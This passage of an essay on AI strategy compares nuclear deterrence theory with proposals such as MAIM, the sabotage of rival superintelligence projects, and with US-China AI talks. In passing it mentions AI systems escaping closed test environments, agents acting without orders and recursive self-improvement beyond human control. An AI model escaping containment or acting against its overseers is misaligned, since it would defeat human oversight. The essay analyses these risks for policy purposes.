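| 5 | 6 | 5 | −3 | 1 |

When the danger reduces the payoff by 3, racing is better whatever the other country does, so both race and get 3 when they could have had 6. When it reduces the payoff by 5, a country that is sure its rival will be cautious prefers to be cautious too, but it still does better by racing if it thinks its rival is more than 20 per cent likely to race. The second case has the same structure as Schelling's householder and burglar, and verification could help by bringing that estimate below 20 per cent. In the first case, an agreement would need a penalty for racing as well as better information, because each country would race even if it knew the other was holding back.

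*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In the simplified game, restraint is rational only if both governments think the danger outweighs the prize and each is fairly confident that the other will also show restraint.

Nobody can measure the danger well enough to settle the matter. The political scientist Seva Gunitsky collected recent estimates of the chance that AI will destroy humanity, most of them between 10 and 25 per cent. In *We're all going to die?* (2026), Gunitsky argues that these figures express personal confidence and look more precise than they are, because there are no past cases to calculate from. Kahn had the same difficulty estimating the chance of accidental nuclear war. But the strategists of 1961 could see that a bomber in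 the open was easier to destroy than a missile in a silo, even without knowing how likely a war was.

### Sabotage or shelter

MAIM is the proposal that sounds most like nuclear deterrence. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, introduced it in the 2025 paper "Superintelligence Strategy". Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human abilities in nearly every kind of thinking. They reasoned that a country that alone controlled such a system could dominate the others, and that a country that lost control of one would endanger everybody. They therefore expected rivals to sabotage any such project before it succeeded, by secretly spoiling its training or, at the extreme, destroying its data centres. If every government expected this, none would try to get far ahead.

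They most want to deter "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers. This is a clearer threshold than "AGI" but less clear than a missile launch, because companies may hand over their research to AI gradually.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr objects that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of nuclear deterrence. MAIM works only if each side can disable the other's project by striking first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence. They describe it as preemption, similar to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, and hope it will prevent a dangerous race for some years, until countries can verify an agreement.

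Schelling wanted cities exposed but weapons protected, which strengthens Mazarr's objection. An advanced AI project is valuable to its owner, as a city is, but may also become a weapon. In the early stages, leaving it exposed could deter its owner from racing. Near the end, though, the owner would have a reason to finish before an attack came, because a superintelligent system might be able to stop the attack.

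The attacker would also have to know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that observing a rival's progress is harder than MAIM's inventors acknowledge. Suppose a rival has a 1 per cent chance of starting a recursion in any month, and that intelligence agencies detect 90 per cent of real cases but also raise a false alarm in 5 per cent of the months when nothing is happening. Only about 15 per cent of their alarms would be real. Schelling's radar operator, who had to tell bombers from seagulls, faced the same problem.

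Hendrycks and Khoja's best answer is that sabotage can start small. A government that wrongly spoils one training run does far less harm than one that wrongly launches a nuclear attack, and it can watch the response before doing more. Some critics also say the threat would not deter anyone, because a country loses its project whether it stops or is sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that if rivals threaten only the most dangerous methods, a country can keep its project by using safer ones. That works only if rivals can tell which methods the country is using, so the proposal still depends on good intelligence.

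Two other RAND researchers, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), began from the opposite assumption. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against a rival's AI-enabled forces, so that no sudden advance by a rival leads to disaster. The strategy is inspired by the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry, and aims neither to win the race to AGI nor to slow it. Mazarr's plan is similar, but adds a formal American promise not to attack China's AI projects. He recommends hiding, dispersing and hardening data centres, which is close to what Wohlstetter recommended for bombers.

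Hendrycks and Khoja advise countries not to harden their data centres in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. If a country did so while refusing to negotiate, Hendrycks and Khoja would treat this as evidence of hostile intent. An official who consulted both groups would get contradictory advice about hardening the same data centre. Kaysen and Hitch, by contrast, had argued about the number of missiles, not about whether to protect them.

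Other surveys of the field have found the same lack of agreement. Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior national security figures and found no consensus among them on how to preserve security in a world with powerful AI. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) calls the debates polarised, and *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) describes six archetypal strategies from which a government could learn. It may be fairer to compare the field with nuclear strategy in early 1958, when Wohlstetter and Schelling had not yet combined their ideas and "stability" had no agreed meaning.

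### Who knows, and who owns

In the 1950s the Air Force could show RAND where its bombers were and how quickly they could take off. Companies hold most of the equivalent information about AI. Pruet and colleagues write that AI strategy depends on better information from the laboratories, as deterrence once depended on what nuclear scientists knew. But most of those scientists worked in government-funded laboratories, whereas OpenAI decides for itself what to disclose and has a commercial interest in how governments respond.

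Building a theory takes less of this information than making policy does. Schelling built his models without secret data, and RAND's researchers modeled the AGI race without it too. The missing facts matter when an official has to decide which row of the table describes the real world.

Few people understand both AI and nuclear strategy. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy research organisation, told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that AI experts know the new technology but not nuclear deterrence, and that the reverse is true of nuclear experts. A team like Wohlstetter's would now need people from competing companies, some of whom could not get security clearances.

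Ownership is a larger difference. Kennedy could order locks for NATO's nuclear weapons because they belonged to the United States, but the Pentagon has to negotiate with AI companies over how it may use their models. The government still has power over these companies, as it showed by using export controls against Anthropic. But export controls are much cruder than locks because they can take a model away from users who were doing no harm.

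Private ownership also gives companies a role that arms makers did not have. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower progress, evaluators inside the companies, common safety standards and, where possible, coordination with authoritarian governments. Ferguson (2026), in *AIpocalypse Now*, regards the sudden enthusiasm for this idea as a bad sign. It is hard to imagine the makers of the Minuteman missile leading such a campaign. But they earned nothing extra if a missile was fired, whereas AI companies earn money each time someone uses a model, so a company that slows down gives up sales. An attack on its data centre would also harm its customers.

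### The speed of change

Polaris took about four years to go from a Navy programme to its first patrol, and submarines have remained hard to find ever since. Strategists had time to build a theory around weapons whose main features changed slowly. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on detecting submarines ten times faster, so that the next ten years produce a century's worth of progress. In that scenario, before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines made its first patrol, detection technology would be about fifty years beyond the level expected at the end of that submarine's service.

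This is a thought experiment, and the physics of the ocean may keep submarines hard to find. Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, gave several reasons in their interview. Seawater blocks radar, submarines are becoming quieter while oceans become noisier, and a country can use decoys and jamming. An attacker also has to find every submarine at once. If it had an independent 95 per cent chance of locating each of ten submarines, it would still miss at least one about 40 per cent of the time, and a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads.

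They think a country could also try to prevent retaliation by disabling the enemy's communications or building much better missile defences. They accept that AI might create temporary openings, as American technology and geography did from the 1960s to the 1980s, when the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines. But as long as retaliation remains likely, no country can use superior AI to dominate a nuclear-armed rival completely.

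That conclusion weakens the case for MAIM, which assumes that a country with sole control of superintelligence might escape nuclear retaliation. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford doubts that any country would get far enough ahead to dominate, since the United States had only a modest lead from 2022 to 2025. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a lead of months could become overwhelming once AI systems do the research that improves AI. The size of the US lead up to 2025 cannot settle this, because nobody had fully automated AI research by then.

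### Suspicion at home and partners abroad

Most of the resistance to Kennedy's civilian strategists came from military officers. Party mattered less, and two Republicans, Bundy and McCloy, worked for Kennedy. AI researchers have faced more political suspicion, most visibly when the administration removed the new head of CAISI, apparently because he had worked for Anthropic. But some Republicans, including Senator Budd and Representative Obernolte, have supported CAISI, which suggests that officials distrust particular companies and funders more than they distrust expertise.

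AI Frontiers describes countering China's AI ambitions as a rare point of agreement between Republicans and Democrats. That agreement helps researchers who test Chinese models but hinders those who want both countries to slow down. Arms control theorists had the same problem with the Soviet Union, and they responded by arguing that restraint served American interests.

The nuclear strategists also needed Soviet officials to accept the idea. Chinese experts do not seem to share MAIM's main assumption. Mazarr writes that, by most reports, they expect gradual competition, do not foresee a moment of severe strategic disadvantage, and value the spread and practical use of AI as much as the most capable models. China's nuclear history is another reason for doubt. Gavin observes in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* that until recently China seemed fairly relaxed about facing two rivals with far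 more nuclear weapons, a situation that would have alarmed Wohlstetter.

Chinese officials do worry about some of the same dangers as American researchers. Gunitsky notes that in September 2026 the state security minister warned of risks from American AI to Chinese infrastructure, and the internet regulator warned about models escaping closed test environments. That month, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the channel to the nuclear hotline. It quotes nearly identical announcements from both sides, except that the White House uses the term "SI" and the Chinese State Council uses "AI". According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), the two governments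 also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

Crisis communication is the closest match between the two cases. Washington and Moscow agreed to the hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis, so in this respect the United States and China moved earlier. But an "incident" could mean anything from a stolen model to a cyberattack by an AI agent acting without orders, and a channel is much less useful if the two sides have different ideas of when to use it. The United States and China have not agreed on how to limit AI. Soviet leaders took years to accept the American argument against missile defences, so China's present views do not rule out a later agreement.

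### Three uses of the comparison

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI law and governance, made the most hopeful use of the nuclear case in a 2019 article in *Contemporary Security Policy*. He drew on Adler's account of American arms control experts to argue that an organised community of experts could help bring about limits on military AI. He also argued that international norms can slow the spread of weapons, and that complex military AI systems will have accidents that human supervision cannot reliably prevent.

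But Adler's experts had a specific claim to spread, that missile defences would speed up the arms race. Military AI covers target recognition, planning, cyberattack and much else, so no single claim of this kind applies to all of it. Many of its experts also work for companies that sell it. Maas could reply that the Boston seminars began before their members agreed, and that they reached some agreement by organising. This is a good reason to form such a community, but it does not show that governments will follow its advice.

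In an essay for a Stanford workshop on emerging technology, Gavin uses the same history to warn people who apply "stability" to AI that strategists never settled on one definition. Limits can also have unwelcome effects. After the 1972 agreements limited the number of missiles, both countries spent heavily on improving their quality. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union deployed the SS-20, a missile aimed at Western Europe. It was mobile and therefore harder to destroy, which strategists had called stabilising, but its deployment caused a political crisis in the Western alliance. A limit on computing could likewise push countries to compete on better algorithms, which are harder to inspect. Gavin concludes that what states want to do with their technologies may matter more than which technologies they have.

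Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* argues that people working on AI will continue to find nuclear deterrence theory useful because no other body of strategic thought is as rich. That is true, but it does not make the theory fit AI. Loss of control is a stronger answer to Gavin. If an AI system does something that neither government wants, diplomacy over Taiwan or trade will not have prevented it. The two governments would still need containment, monitoring and some way to explain the incident to each other, which are close to the precautions Schelling proposed for accidents.

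Matias, who studies technology policy and calls for research independent of industry, is more concerned with the experts themselves. After reading Wilson's history of the arms control advisers, he suspected that "safety" and "alignment" could serve the AI industry the way "stability" served weapons researchers, because insiders who define such words can steer policy. He cites the physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin, who became known for opposing a missile defence in *Scientific American*. According to Wilson, they had first submitted a draft supporting it, and they held contracts with weapons makers. Matias also thinks that experts gain influence when they direct attention from visible harms to speculative future ones.

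The funding gives him some support. RAND paid for its study of the AGI race partly with philanthropic gifts, including some from Open Philanthropy, although it states that donors have no influence over its findings. Hendrycks and Khoja defended MAIM in AI Frontiers, which their employer funds. But AI Frontiers also published the article on MAIM's observability problem, and RAND's researchers are among MAIM's sharpest critics, so the funding has not produced a single view.

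Evaluations are a better answer to Matias because other people can check them. If a tester reports that a model helped novices plan a cyberattack, another tester can repeat the experiment, whatever the first tester's motives were. Nobody could test whether SAC would survive a real attack. Outsiders can repeat an AI test only if they have access to the model and a description of the method, which companies and governments often withhold. Matias wants universities, nonprofits, auditors and public agencies to employ independent evaluators in stable jobs. He admits that this is also a financial argument, since researchers like him would benefit.
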